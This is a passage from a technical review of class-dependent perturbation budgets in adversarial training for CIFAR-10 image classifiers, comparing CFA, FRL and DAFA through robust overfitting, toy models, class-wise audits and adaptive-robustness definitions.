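Wei and colleagues explain the success of larger budgets differently, through robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising until the end of training while accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then falls. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) measured this effect on CIFAR-10 in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. Robust test error rose from 43.2% shortly after the first drop in the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights, to 51.4% by the end of training. For TRADES, it rose from 44.1% to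 50.6%.

Wei and colleagues trained models with different radii, each shared by all classes. Radii above 8/255 hurt the hard classes in epochs 101 to 120, just after the first drop, but helped them by epochs 181 to 200. Wei and colleagues conclude that a larger radius mainly reduces overfitting, and that this is how FRL helped hard classes.

Applying the sweep's measurements to FRL is an inference. FRL's worst class did lose less between the best and last checkpoints, 2.3 points compared with 3.2 for TRADES and 5.0 for TRADES with CFA. But it was already 3.7 points ahead of TRADES at the best checkpoint, before late overfitting could matter much. FRL's extra loss weights may account for that lead.

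Overfitting doesn't explain DAFA's gain well. Lee and colleagues lowered the learning rate at epochs 100 and 105 and scored epochs 106 to 110, which corresponds to the early part of the sweep. Based on the sweep, larger budgets should have hurt at that stage, but they helped with TRADES. The full method also gained about as much on CFA's longer schedule (9.3 points) as on its own (9.2), so its benefit doesn't seem to grow with training time.

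The link between radius and overfitting is more complicated than Wei and colleagues suggest. In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) found that robust overfitting began whenever they lowered the learning rate and did not occur if they never lowered it. They argue that smaller updates let the network memorize attacked training images that it previously got wrong. When they varied the training radius from 0 to 20/255, overfitting grew until about 10/255 and then shrank, because a weak attack leaves little to memorize and a very strong one makes memorizing hard.

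So raising a shared radius from 8/255 to 10/255 should make overfitting worse. Only a much larger increase, towards Remargin's cap of 16/255, should reduce it. Overfitting may peak at a smaller radius for a hard class, because its attacked images are harder to fit, but the sweep covers only overall accuracy. *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024) also links larger radii to more damage late in training. Based on ablations, it attributes much of this damage to sharper curvature, meaning the loss changes more steeply as the weights move.

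Wang and colleagues also found that overfitting on one class shows up as test errors on another. Suppose an attack makes the network mistake a training cat for a dog, and the network later memorizes this image as a cat. It has then learned to treat some dog-like pixel patterns as signs of a cat, and an attacker can use those patterns to make it mistake test dogs for cats. After the learning rate dropped, training errors in one direction predicted new test errors in the opposite direction. Memorizing fewer cat images might therefore protect dogs more than cats, which doesn't fit well with the idea that larger budgets help a hard class by reducing overfitting on its own images.

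### Two effects of the same radius

The theoretical models behind CFA and DAFA seem to contradict each other because each leaves out the effect the other describes. In CFA's model, the radius changes only how heavily the classifier relies on the reliable feature, while in DAFA's, unequal radii only move the decision boundary.

Neither paper combines the two effects, but it takes only a small change to CFA's model. Give each class its own training radius and let the classifier subtract an offset $c$:

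$$f(x) = \mathrm{sign}\big(w\,x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_{d+1} - c\big)$$

A larger $w$ means more reliance on the reliable feature $x_1$, and a larger $c$ favours the hard class. With $\bar\epsilon$ for the average of the two radii, which must be below $\eta$, the values that give the highest training accuracy under attack are

$$w^* = \frac{1}{4(\eta-\bar\epsilon)}\,\ln\frac{p_{+1}\,p_{-1}}{(1-p_{+1})(1-p_{-1})}$$

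$$c^* = \frac{1}{4(\eta-\bar\epsilon)}\,\ln\frac{p_{-1}(1-p_{-1})}{p_{+1}(1-p_{+1})} + \frac{d\,(\epsilon_{\text{hard}}-\epsilon_{\text{easy}})}{2}$$

The reliance $w^*$ depends only on the average radius. The difference between the radii affects only the offset, moving the boundary as in DAFA's model. Raising the hard class's radius increases the average, which makes the classifier rely more on a feature that is often wrong for this class. It also increases the difference, which moves the boundary in the class's favour.

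Which effect is larger depends on how large the budgets already are. The table uses the same numbers as the earlier example of CFA's model, where $\eta=0.2$, and gives the hard class's robust accuracy at a test radius of 0.1.

| Easy class's budget | Hard class's budget 0.02 smaller | Equal budgets | Hard class's budget 0.02 larger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 87.1% | 88.5% | 89.6% |
| 0.15 | 84.4% | 83.7% | 81.8% |

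The hard class gains from a larger budget in the first row and from a smaller one in the second, although the data and the test are the same. Near $\eta$, a small increase in the average radius greatly changes the reliance, and this effect outweighs the shift of the boundary.

However, CFA also raises the easy class's budget, and in this model, giving the hard class a larger budget is always better if the average radius stays fixed. The model can explain CFA's gain only if the classes form groups. In a run that Wei and colleagues plot, bird, cat, deer and dog all trained below 8/255. These animals resemble each other, so CFA lowered the average radius among the classes that the network has to tell apart, while keeping their radii fairly similar. DAFA instead shifts budget from an animal to a harder one that resembles it.

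The two-class model can imitate both changes if the easy class stands for a neighbour such as dog. The test radius is still 0.1.

| Change | Neighbour's budget | Hard class's budget | Neighbour, robust accuracy | Hard class, robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.15 | 0.15 | 90.1% | 83.7% |
| Lower both budgets | 0.13 | 0.13 | 90.1% | 87.0% |
| Shift budget to the hard class | 0.13 | 0.17 | 88.7% | 86.2% |
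| Do both | 0.11 | 0.15 | 87.7% | 89.5% |

Lowering both budgets and shifting budget between the classes each help the hard class, and they help more together. If real networks behave like this, CFA and DAFA rely on different effects, and a trainer could combine them. This is still speculative because it assumes that the features separating cats from dogs depend mainly on the budgets of those two classes, which nobody seems to have measured.

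Independent work supports the less intuitive half of the argument, that a larger training radius can lower robust accuracy. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, study a linear classifier with fewer training points than features. One feature carries the class, with the two centres a distance $r$ apart, and the attack changes only that feature. After training at radius $\epsilon_{\text{tr}}$, the robust error is

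$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{r/2-\epsilon_{\text{tr}}}{\tilde\varphi}\right)$$

where $\tilde\varphi$ is a positive number that depends on the training sample and the test radius. The error rises with every increase in the training radius. For 10,000 features with noise of standard deviation 1, 50 training points, $r=12$ and a test radius of 4.5, it goes from roughly 26% with ordinary training to 44% with training at the test radius. The attack shrinks the useful feature in the training data, so the classifier fits the accidental differences between its few examples instead. It becomes a little less sensitive to attack and much worse on clean inputs.

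The same thing happened with photographs. When the attack added motion blur to images of birds, adversarial training raised robust error with 20 training images but lowered it with 50. On small subsets of CIFAR-10, training against a 2-by-2-pixel black square also did worse than ordinary training.

DAFA's result with PGD training shows the same pattern, a large drop in accuracy on clean images that outweighs any gain in stability. But those attacks hide part of the object, which an $\ell_\infty$ attack of 8/255 hardly does. A shortage of training images is also a more plausible cause on CIFAR-100, which has 500 per class, than on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000.

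### What each rule measures, and when

DAFA also sets the budgets only once, by comparing classes with one another, and their average is 8/255. CFA compares each class with a fixed level and keeps updating the budgets, so part of its effect may come from a higher average. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of a slightly larger budget shared by all classes on CIFAR-10. They attacked every network at 8/255 and chose checkpoints on separate validation images.

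| PGD training radius | Clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8/255 | 84.85% | 50.80% |
| 8.8/255 | 82.13% | 51.65% |
| 9.6/255 | 83.60% | 51.81% |

The gain of one point is well above the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.23 points at 8/255. Adding 500,000 unlabelled images to the training data reduced the gain to 0.4 points. There was no similar improvement with TRADES, possibly because it already controls the trade-off with clean accuracy.

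CFA's budgets follow the same pattern. Used alone, they raised average robust accuracy by 0.9 points with PGD training and 0.1 with TRADES. A slightly larger average radius could explain these gains, although Wei and colleagues don't report that average. It would not explain the worst class's gain, because in their sweep a larger shared radius made hard classes less robust at this stage of training. Gowal and colleagues give no figures by class.

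The timing of the updates could also matter, because CFA's budgets grow when the learning rate drops and the network starts to memorize its training images. If a hard class's training accuracy under attack rises from 30% to 45%, its budget rises from 6.4/255 to 7.6/255. Wang and colleagues recommend strengthening the attack after the learning rate drops to counter overfitting, and CFA does this automatically. DAFA's budgets are fixed, but its schedule ends ten epochs after the first drop, which leaves little time for overfitting. No published test compares CFA with a version whose budgets stop changing.

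### An experiment that could decide

The controlled comparison of smaller, equal and larger budgets outlined earlier could also separate these explanations. Someone would have to run it at an average radius of 8/255 with both PGD training and TRADES, and score every network twice, at a fixed epoch soon after the first learning-rate drop and at the end. A few extra runs would test particular mechanisms:

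| Possible explanation | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- |
| PGD training lacks clean images | Larger budgets hurt with PGD training, but not after adding a clean loss term |
| Larger budgets reduce overfitting | They help hard classes at the end of training but not soon after the drop |
| CFA lowers the radius within a group of similar classes | Cats gain when all the animals get the same smaller budget and the vehicles get a larger one |
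| CFA raises the average radius | Its gain disappears when the average stays at 8/255 |
| CFA responds to memorizing | Its gain shrinks when the budgets stop changing before the drop |

More than one of these explanations could be true. The most useful first runs would use TRADES with smaller budgets for hard classes, because the conflict between CFA and DAFA currently depends on a gain of 0.8 points in that setting, or eight test images. If that gain disappears when the average radius is fixed, the choice of training loss could explain most of the disagreement.

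## Whether a smaller training budget weakens a class's protection

Cutting the training budget for cats from 8/255 to 6/255 may strengthen or weaken the class's protection, depending on what protection means. If it means accuracy under the usual 8/255 attack, a smaller training budget can improve it. If it means resistance to stronger attacks, nobody seems to have tested it in networks with class-dependent budgets. If it means what users can rely on when told that a network is robust, it depends less on the training budget than on the radius at which each class is tested.

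### Accuracy at the usual test radius

Adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness at any radius, so a smaller budget doesn't remove a guarantee. CFA's smaller budgets for hard classes coincided with higher worst-class robust accuracy at 8/255, while DAFA's larger budgets for hard classes lowered it under PGD training. The training budget is therefore a poor predictor of a class's robustness.

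Class-by-class results for CFA suggest the same conclusion. Wei and colleagues found that, under AutoAttack, TRADES with full CFA was clearly more accurate than TRADES with ordinary weight averaging on birds, cats, deer and frogs, and slightly less accurate on horses and ships. Dogs are in neither group, although their budget was below 8/255 in the PGD training run whose budgets Wei and colleagues plot. Frogs gained, although their budget in that run was above 8/255. The two runs used different losses, and full CFA changes more than the budgets, so this comparison can't isolate the budgets' effect. But it gives no sign that the classes with reduced budgets lost protection at 8/255.

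### Attacks stronger than 8/255

For each image there is a smallest change that makes the network misclassify it:

$$r(x) = \min\{\|\delta\|_\infty : f(x+\delta) \ne y\}$$

Robust accuracy at radius $\epsilon$ is the share of images with $r(x) > \epsilon$. A test at 8/255 therefore measures one point on the curve of accuracy against radius. Two networks can have the same accuracy on cats at 8/255 and very different accuracies at 12/255.

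The curves can cross in CFA's model. The next table gives the hard class's accuracy when both classes share one training radius. It uses the same numbers as the earlier example of that model, with 100 fragile features, $\eta=0.2$ and a reliable feature that is right for 70% of the hard class.

| Test radius | Training radius 0.10 | Training radius 0.15 | Training radius 0.18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
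| 0 | 96.9% | 91.9% | 72.1% |
| 0.1 | 85.5% | 79.9% | 70.2% |
| 0.2 | 60.2% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| 0.3 | 27.9% | 45.8% | 69.5% |

At a test radius of 0.1, the smallest training radius is best for the hard class, but at 0.2 it is worst. The classifier trained with the largest radius relies mostly on the reliable feature, so its accuracy stays near 70% at every test radius in the table and drops only under stronger attacks, to 65% at 0.4 and 48% at 0.5. The classifier trained with the smallest radius still uses the fragile features, which help until the attack is strong enough to reverse them. Someone who tested only at 0.1 would correctly find that a smaller budget helps the hard class, but would miss that it leaves the class nearly defenceless at 0.3.

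It is unknown whether this happens to cats. The main CIFAR-10 results for CFA, FRL and DAFA come from attacks of 8/255. No published study of networks with class-dependent budgets seems to report class-by-class accuracy at several radii, smallest successful perturbations or certified radii. The nearest evidence comes from the earlier tests of networks with a shared budget, which Medi and colleagues ran at increasing radii and Ma and colleagues ran at 16/255.

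The missing test takes little computation compared with training. Anyone with the trained networks could rerun the attack at 4/255, 12/255 and 16/255 and plot each class's accuracy against attack size. If CFA's accuracy on cats started above the baseline's but fell below it just past 8/255, the gain would depend on attackers staying within that limit.

### A class-by-class audit

*GF-Score*, by Shah and colleagues, replaces attacks with a formula, so it can compare classes without choosing a test radius. It has four steps:

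1. Run the network once on each image.
2. Subtract the highest output for any wrong class from the output for the correct class, and replace a negative result with zero.
3. Multiply by $\sqrt{\pi/2} \approx 1.25$.
4. Average the results for each class.

If the network outputs 0.5 for cat and 0.3 for dog on a cat image, the image's score is $1.25 \times 0.2 = 0.25$. A misclassified image gets a score of zero. Shah and colleagues interpret the score as a certified lower bound on the Euclidean length of any change to the image that could alter the network's prediction.

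That interpretation relies on a bound that holds if the difference between two outputs can change by at most about 0.8 per unit of distance. This is true of a network whose outputs are averages over Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 added to the input, but not of networks in general. An ordinary network can be very confident about an image and still change its answer after a tiny perturbation.

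Shah and colleagues adjust a temperature, a constant that rescales the network's raw outputs before they become probabilities. For one ImageNet network, this raised the average score from 0.280 to 0.575 without changing any predictions. A low enough temperature would give every correctly classified image the maximum score of 1.25, however close it was to the decision boundary. The scores are therefore better read as a measure of confidence that tends to go along with robustness than as guaranteed distances to that boundary. Across the 17 CIFAR-10 networks, the unadjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 with accuracy under attack.

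With that caution, the class scores are still informative. These four networks, under their leaderboard names, show the range:

| Network | Accuracy under attack | Average score | Cat | Dog | Strongest class | Gini coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rebuffi_extra | 82.3% | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.368 | 0.616 | 0.135 |
| Wu2020 | 73.7% | 0.105 | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.158 | 0.194 |
| Augustin2020 | 72.9% | 0.488 | 0.218 | 0.336 | 0.652 | 0.142 |
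| Engstrom2019 | 69.2% | 0.126 | 0.038 | 0.024 | 0.258 | 0.327 |

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is 0 when all classes score the same and approaches 1 when one class accounts for the entire total. Wu2020 and Augustin2020 have almost the same accuracy under attack, but their average scores differ by a factor of more than four, which again suggests that the scores are not distances.

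Shah and colleagues conclude that networks with higher average scores treat classes less equally, because the gap between the strongest and weakest class tends to be larger. By that measure, Wu2020 is the fairest of the 17 networks and Augustin2020 the least fair. But Augustin2020 is fairer than Wu2020 by the Gini coefficient, and its weakest class scores more than four times as high, so the smaller gap in Wu2020 does not mean better protection for cat images.

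One of the proposed summary scores can rise when a class gets worse, even if no other class improves. The score is the average over classes minus half the gap between the strongest and weakest classes. If the strongest of ten classes lost 0.10 and remained the strongest, the average would fall by 0.01 and the penalty by 0.05, so the score would rise by 0.04.

The audit is also too imprecise to distinguish the weakest classes of the lower-scoring networks from one another. With 1,000 images per class, the paper's error bound is 0.069 for all ten classes at 95% confidence. In the four networks where dog scored lowest, cat scored at most 0.015 higher.

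None of the 22 networks in the study used CFA, FRL or DAFA. Networks trained with these methods would be easy to audit, because the audit needs no attack and no retraining. But a smaller budget could change how confident a network is about cats without changing how robust it is, so attacks at several radii would still be needed alongside the audit's scores.

### Testing each class at its own radius

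Suppose a company trains a network with a perturbation radius of 6/255 for cats and 10/255 for automobiles, tests each class at its own training radius, and announces that the network resists attacks on 50% of images in both classes. Even if the figures are accurate, they could give the false impression that both classes are equally protected, since the cat images were tested against smaller perturbations.

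The papers on the three main methods (Wei et al., Xu et al. and Lee et al.) all use one test radius for every class. FRL also measures boundary errors at that common radius while it adjusts the training budgets. DAFA compares the classes at the end of its warm-up, when their budgets are still equal.

CFA does use unequal radii internally, because it measures each class's training accuracy $t_k$ under an attack with that class's current budget. This does no harm when CFA uses the accuracies to set budgets, but it makes them a misleading measure of progress. In the earlier feedback loop example, the hard class had an accuracy of 30% at 8/255 and the easy class 80%, a gap of 50 points. Once the budgets settle at 6.8/255 for the hard class and 9.8/255 for the easy class, the logged accuracies are 35% and 73%. The logged gap is now 38 points, although the network in this example has not changed.

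A rule that chose test radii from a network's performance would give weaker classes smaller radii, and so easier tests, which could make any network look fair. A defensible reason for testing classes at different radii has to come from outside the network, for instance from the images themselves.

### Equal robustness or adaptive robustness

Xu and colleagues want every class to be equally safe from the same attacker. They call this equalized robustness, and define it by requiring, for each class $y$,

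$$\Pr\big(\exists\, \|\delta\| \le \epsilon:\ f(x+\delta) \ne y \,\big|\, Y=y\big) \;\approx\; \Pr\big(\exists\, \|\delta\| \le \epsilon:\ f(x+\delta) \ne Y\big)$$

The left side is the robust error of one class, the right side is the robust error over all classes, and both use the same $\epsilon$. The paper's examples are a traffic-sign recognizer that performs well overall but is vulnerable on a few signs, and a face-identification system that gives some ethnic groups less security than others. Using a smaller test radius for the worse-served group would not solve the problem in the second case.

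The definition only compares robustness between classes, so an ordinarily trained network that fails on every attacked image fully satisfies it. FRL avoids this by minimizing the overall robust error and treating equality between classes as a constraint.

Other researchers question whether one radius suits every image. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, point out that the usual definition assumes the correct label stays the same everywhere within $\epsilon$ of an image. If a real cat and a real dog lie closer together than that, a network that classifies both correctly counts as non-robust on both. They therefore compare the network $f$ with a reference classifier $g$, such as human vision. A perturbation of at most $\epsilon$ is adversarial only if

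$$f(x) = g(x), \qquad g(x+\delta) = g(x), \qquad f(x+\delta) \ne g(x)$$

Under this definition, changing a cat until people see a dog is not an attack. An image that the network misclassifies without any perturbation doesn't count either, so this risk resembles boundary error more than robust error. The paper proves that accuracy and this kind of robustness don't conflict if the reference classifier is as accurate as possible. For the usual definition of robustness, it proves the same only if practically no image has a point of another class within $\epsilon$.

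Under this argument, the radius stays at $\epsilon$ for every image, and only perturbations that change what the image shows are exempt, so no class as a whole gets a smaller budget.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, go further and drop the fixed radius. They object that a large radius forces errors where classes lie close together, while a small one gives up protection where classes are far apart. Around an image $x$, they require a constant answer on the region

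$$V_x = \{x' : \rho(x,x') < \rho(x', \text{nearest point of another class})\}$$

where $\rho$ is the distance. (Their definition covers two classes and also treats points with an evenly split label as belonging to the other side.) If $x$ is at 0 on a line and the only point of the other class is at 10, the region includes everything below 5. It extends halfway towards the other class and without limit in the other direction.

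A classifier that gives every point the label of the nearest possible image is constant on each of these regions and as accurate as any classifier can be. No equally accurate classifier can be robust on strictly larger regions around every image. The paper proves that nearest-neighbour and kernel methods approach this ideal with enough data, under suitable conditions, but does not prove this for neural networks.

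Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, turn a similar idea into a loss. Let $h^B$ be a classifier with the lowest possible error, and let $B^h(x)$ be the largest ball around $x$ on which classifier $h$ gives one answer. Their adaptive robust loss is

$$\ell^{ar}(h,x,y) = \mathbf 1\big\{h(x) \ne y \ \text{ or } \ B^{h^B}(x) \not\subseteq B^h(x)\big\}$$

A classifier has to be robust around each image only as far as the best classifier is. Nobody knows the best classifier for photographs, so a practical version of this requirement uses a ball around each image, with a radius that is a fraction $c$ of the distance to the nearest training example with another label. If $c$ is at most 1/2, balls from different classes never overlap.

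They illustrate the need for this with four points in the plane. The radii below are for $c=1/2$.

| Point | Class | Distance to the nearest point of the other class | Adaptive radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (−1, 0.9) | A | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| (−1, 1.1) | B | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| (1, 0.9) | A | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| (1, 2) | B | 1.1 | 0.55 |

A horizontal boundary at height 1 classifies all four points correctly and withstands every attack of radius below 0.1. However, it passes only 0.1 from the point (1, 0.9), while a boundary that rose towards the right could leave a margin of 0.55 on both sides there. Training with a shared radius of 0.1 favours neither boundary, and no boundary can withstand a shared radius of 0.55 on the left.

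The example also counts against class-dependent radii. Each class contains one crowded point and one isolated point, so no single radius suits both. Where two classes meet, the closest cat and the closest dog are equally far from the other class, so adaptive robustness would give both images the same small radius, whereas CFA and DAFA usually give the two classes different radii. The example supports setting radii by image, as Balaji and colleagues do, but based on distance to other classes rather than on whether an attack on the current network succeeds.

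### How far apart the CIFAR-10 classes are

The adaptive argument could still justify a small budget for cats if many cats lay within a few units of a dog. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) reports that the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance between two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes is 0.212 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 54/255. Every test image is at least 0.220, or 56/255, from any training image of another class.

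Balls around two images start to overlap when their radii add up to the distance between the images. For the closest pair of training images, balls of equal radius start to overlap at 27/255, which is more than three times the usual budget and well above Remargin's cap of 16/255. With $c=1/2$, the adaptive rule would therefore give every CIFAR-10 training image, including cats, a radius of at least 27/255, so the rule does not justify training cats at 6/255.

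The same study's figure for the house-number dataset SVHN is 0.094, or 24/255. Balls of radius 8/255 around examples from different classes therefore don't overlap, but balls of radius 16/255 can, so Remargin's largest budgets could in principle require the model to assign two labels to the same input.

These measurements cover only the images in the dataset, and more images would bring the closest pair nearer together. Balaji and colleagues argue that the ball around one CIFAR-10 bird contains images of deer. The measured distances don't refute this, but any such deer images would have to be outside the training set. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is also a crude measure of resemblance. It depends only on the colour value where two images differ most, so two photographs of the same cat taken a moment apart could be as far from each other as photographs of a cat and a dog. The feature distances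 that Lee and colleagues use for DAFA capture resemblance better, but they can't be compared with 8/255 because they aren't in units of pixel change.

Suggala and colleagues reproduce an earlier study's examples of perturbed images that people would label differently from the originals. One kind of attack there had a Euclidean length of up to 6. Changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of only 1.7 if the values run from 0 to 1. On the same scale, the examples allow changes more than three times as long, so they don't show that changes of 8/255 would make people label a cat as a dog.

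Only the limits of what networks can learn can justify smaller budgets on CIFAR-10. The images are separated well enough that some function classifies all of them correctly and robustly at 8/255, but a ResNet-18 may not find that function from 5,000 pictures of each class, and the function may not work on new pictures. A trainer may reasonably lower the budget for cats because the network fails to learn from stronger attacks on them. The test radius for cats should still stay at 8/255, because the lower budget only accommodates the network's limits.

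### Which classes pay

When a decision boundary moves away from cats, it moves towards dogs or some other neighbouring class. Published results rarely show which classes do worse as a result. Xu and colleagues increase the budget for deer but plot the effect only on deer. Lee and colleagues plot accuracy for each class before and after DAFA, but their tables give only the average and worst-class accuracy.

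The changes in average and worst-class accuracy give a rough bound on how much the other nine classes gained. Ten times the change in average accuracy is the total change over all classes. If the same class was worst in every baseline network, it gained at least as much as worst-class accuracy did, so the other nine together gained at most the remainder. The following figures are percentage points on CIFAR-10 under A3, from tests by Lee and colleagues in which each method followed the same schedule as its TRADES baseline, or nearly the same schedule for FRL.

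| Method | Change in average | Change in worst class | Other nine classes together, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRL | −4.12 | +5.34 | −46.5 |
| CFA, budgets and β only | +0.91 | +2.16 | +6.9 |
| DAFA, budgets only | −0.29 | +2.33 | −5.2 |
| DAFA | −0.75 | +9.22 | −16.7 |

FRL lowers the other nine classes by at least 5.2 points per class and raises the worst class by about the same amount. DAFA raises the worst class by 9.2 points and lowers the others by at least 1.9 points per class. Its budgets alone raise the worst class by 2.3 points and lower the others by at least 0.6 per class. CFA's settings don't seem to lower the other classes on average, although some of that may come from a higher average attack strength, and individual classes can still get worse.

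The losses are unlikely to be spread evenly. DAFA takes most from the classes that resemble the hard one, and these are often poorly protected too. Dogs had about twice the robust error of automobiles after PGD training. Taking accuracy from dogs to help cats may be efficient, but the goal of equal robustness would suggest taking more from automobiles. Anyone who deploys such a network should see accuracy for all ten classes, because the lowest class accuracy can rise while another class drops to just above it.

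### Attacks out of a class and into it

Robust accuracy on a class measures how hard it is to make the network misclassify that class's images, but not how hard it is to make the network assign other images to the class. Both kinds of attack matter for stop signs. Stickers on a stop sign could make a car's network classify it as a speed-limit sign, so that the car drives on. Changes to a speed-limit sign could make the network classify it as a stop sign, so that the car brakes in moving traffic.

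A class's budget can affect the two dangers in opposite ways. As Lee and colleagues explain, training with a larger budget teaches the network to assign a wider range of inputs to that class. In the earlier two-class example, with centres at 1 and −1 and a test radius of 0.3, let the positive class be stop signs and the negative class speed limits:

| Budget for stop signs | Budget for speed limits | Attacks that hide a stop sign | Attacks that fake a stop sign |
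| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 18.4% | 30.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 30.9% | 18.4% |

The percentages are the shares of signs that the network misreads under attack. A larger budget for stop signs makes it harder for an attacker to get the network to miss one, but easier to get it to mistake another sign for one. A smaller budget does the reverse, and neither is safer in general. If missing a stop sign is more dangerous than seeing a false one, the trainer should give stop signs a larger budget even if they are not the hardest class. A rule that sets budgets from error rates alone can't account for how dangerous each error is.

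With more than two classes, measuring the second danger requires running a targeted attack towards "stop" on images of every other class and counting the successes. An untargeted attack is not enough, because it may turn a speed-limit sign into some other class even if the attacker could also have reached "stop". BAT addresses both directions, but the main comparisons of CFA, FRL and DAFA report only accuracy on the class under attack.

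An attacker who can choose which class to attack can pick the one with the lowest robust accuracy, so the average overstates the protection against them. In tests by Lee and colleagues, a TRADES network misclassified 50% of all attacked CIFAR-10 images but 79% of those from its worst class. Full CFA lowered the worst-class figure to 72% and DAFA lowered it to 69%, so an attacker who picks the weakest class still succeeds about seven times in ten. The attacker would measure each class on a copy of the network or by trial and error, then start from images of the weakest class and probably push them towards its closest neighbour. If a new training method protects cats better, the attacker would repeat the measurement and might switch to deer or dogs.

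Worst-class accuracy is the right summary for an attacker who can choose which class to attack, but not for every attacker. Someone who wants cars to miss stop signs has to attack stop signs, whether or not they are the weakest class, and someone who can choose individual images needs to find only one that the model misclassifies once perturbed. Neither has to keep the perturbation within 8/255 if a larger one would still go unnoticed.
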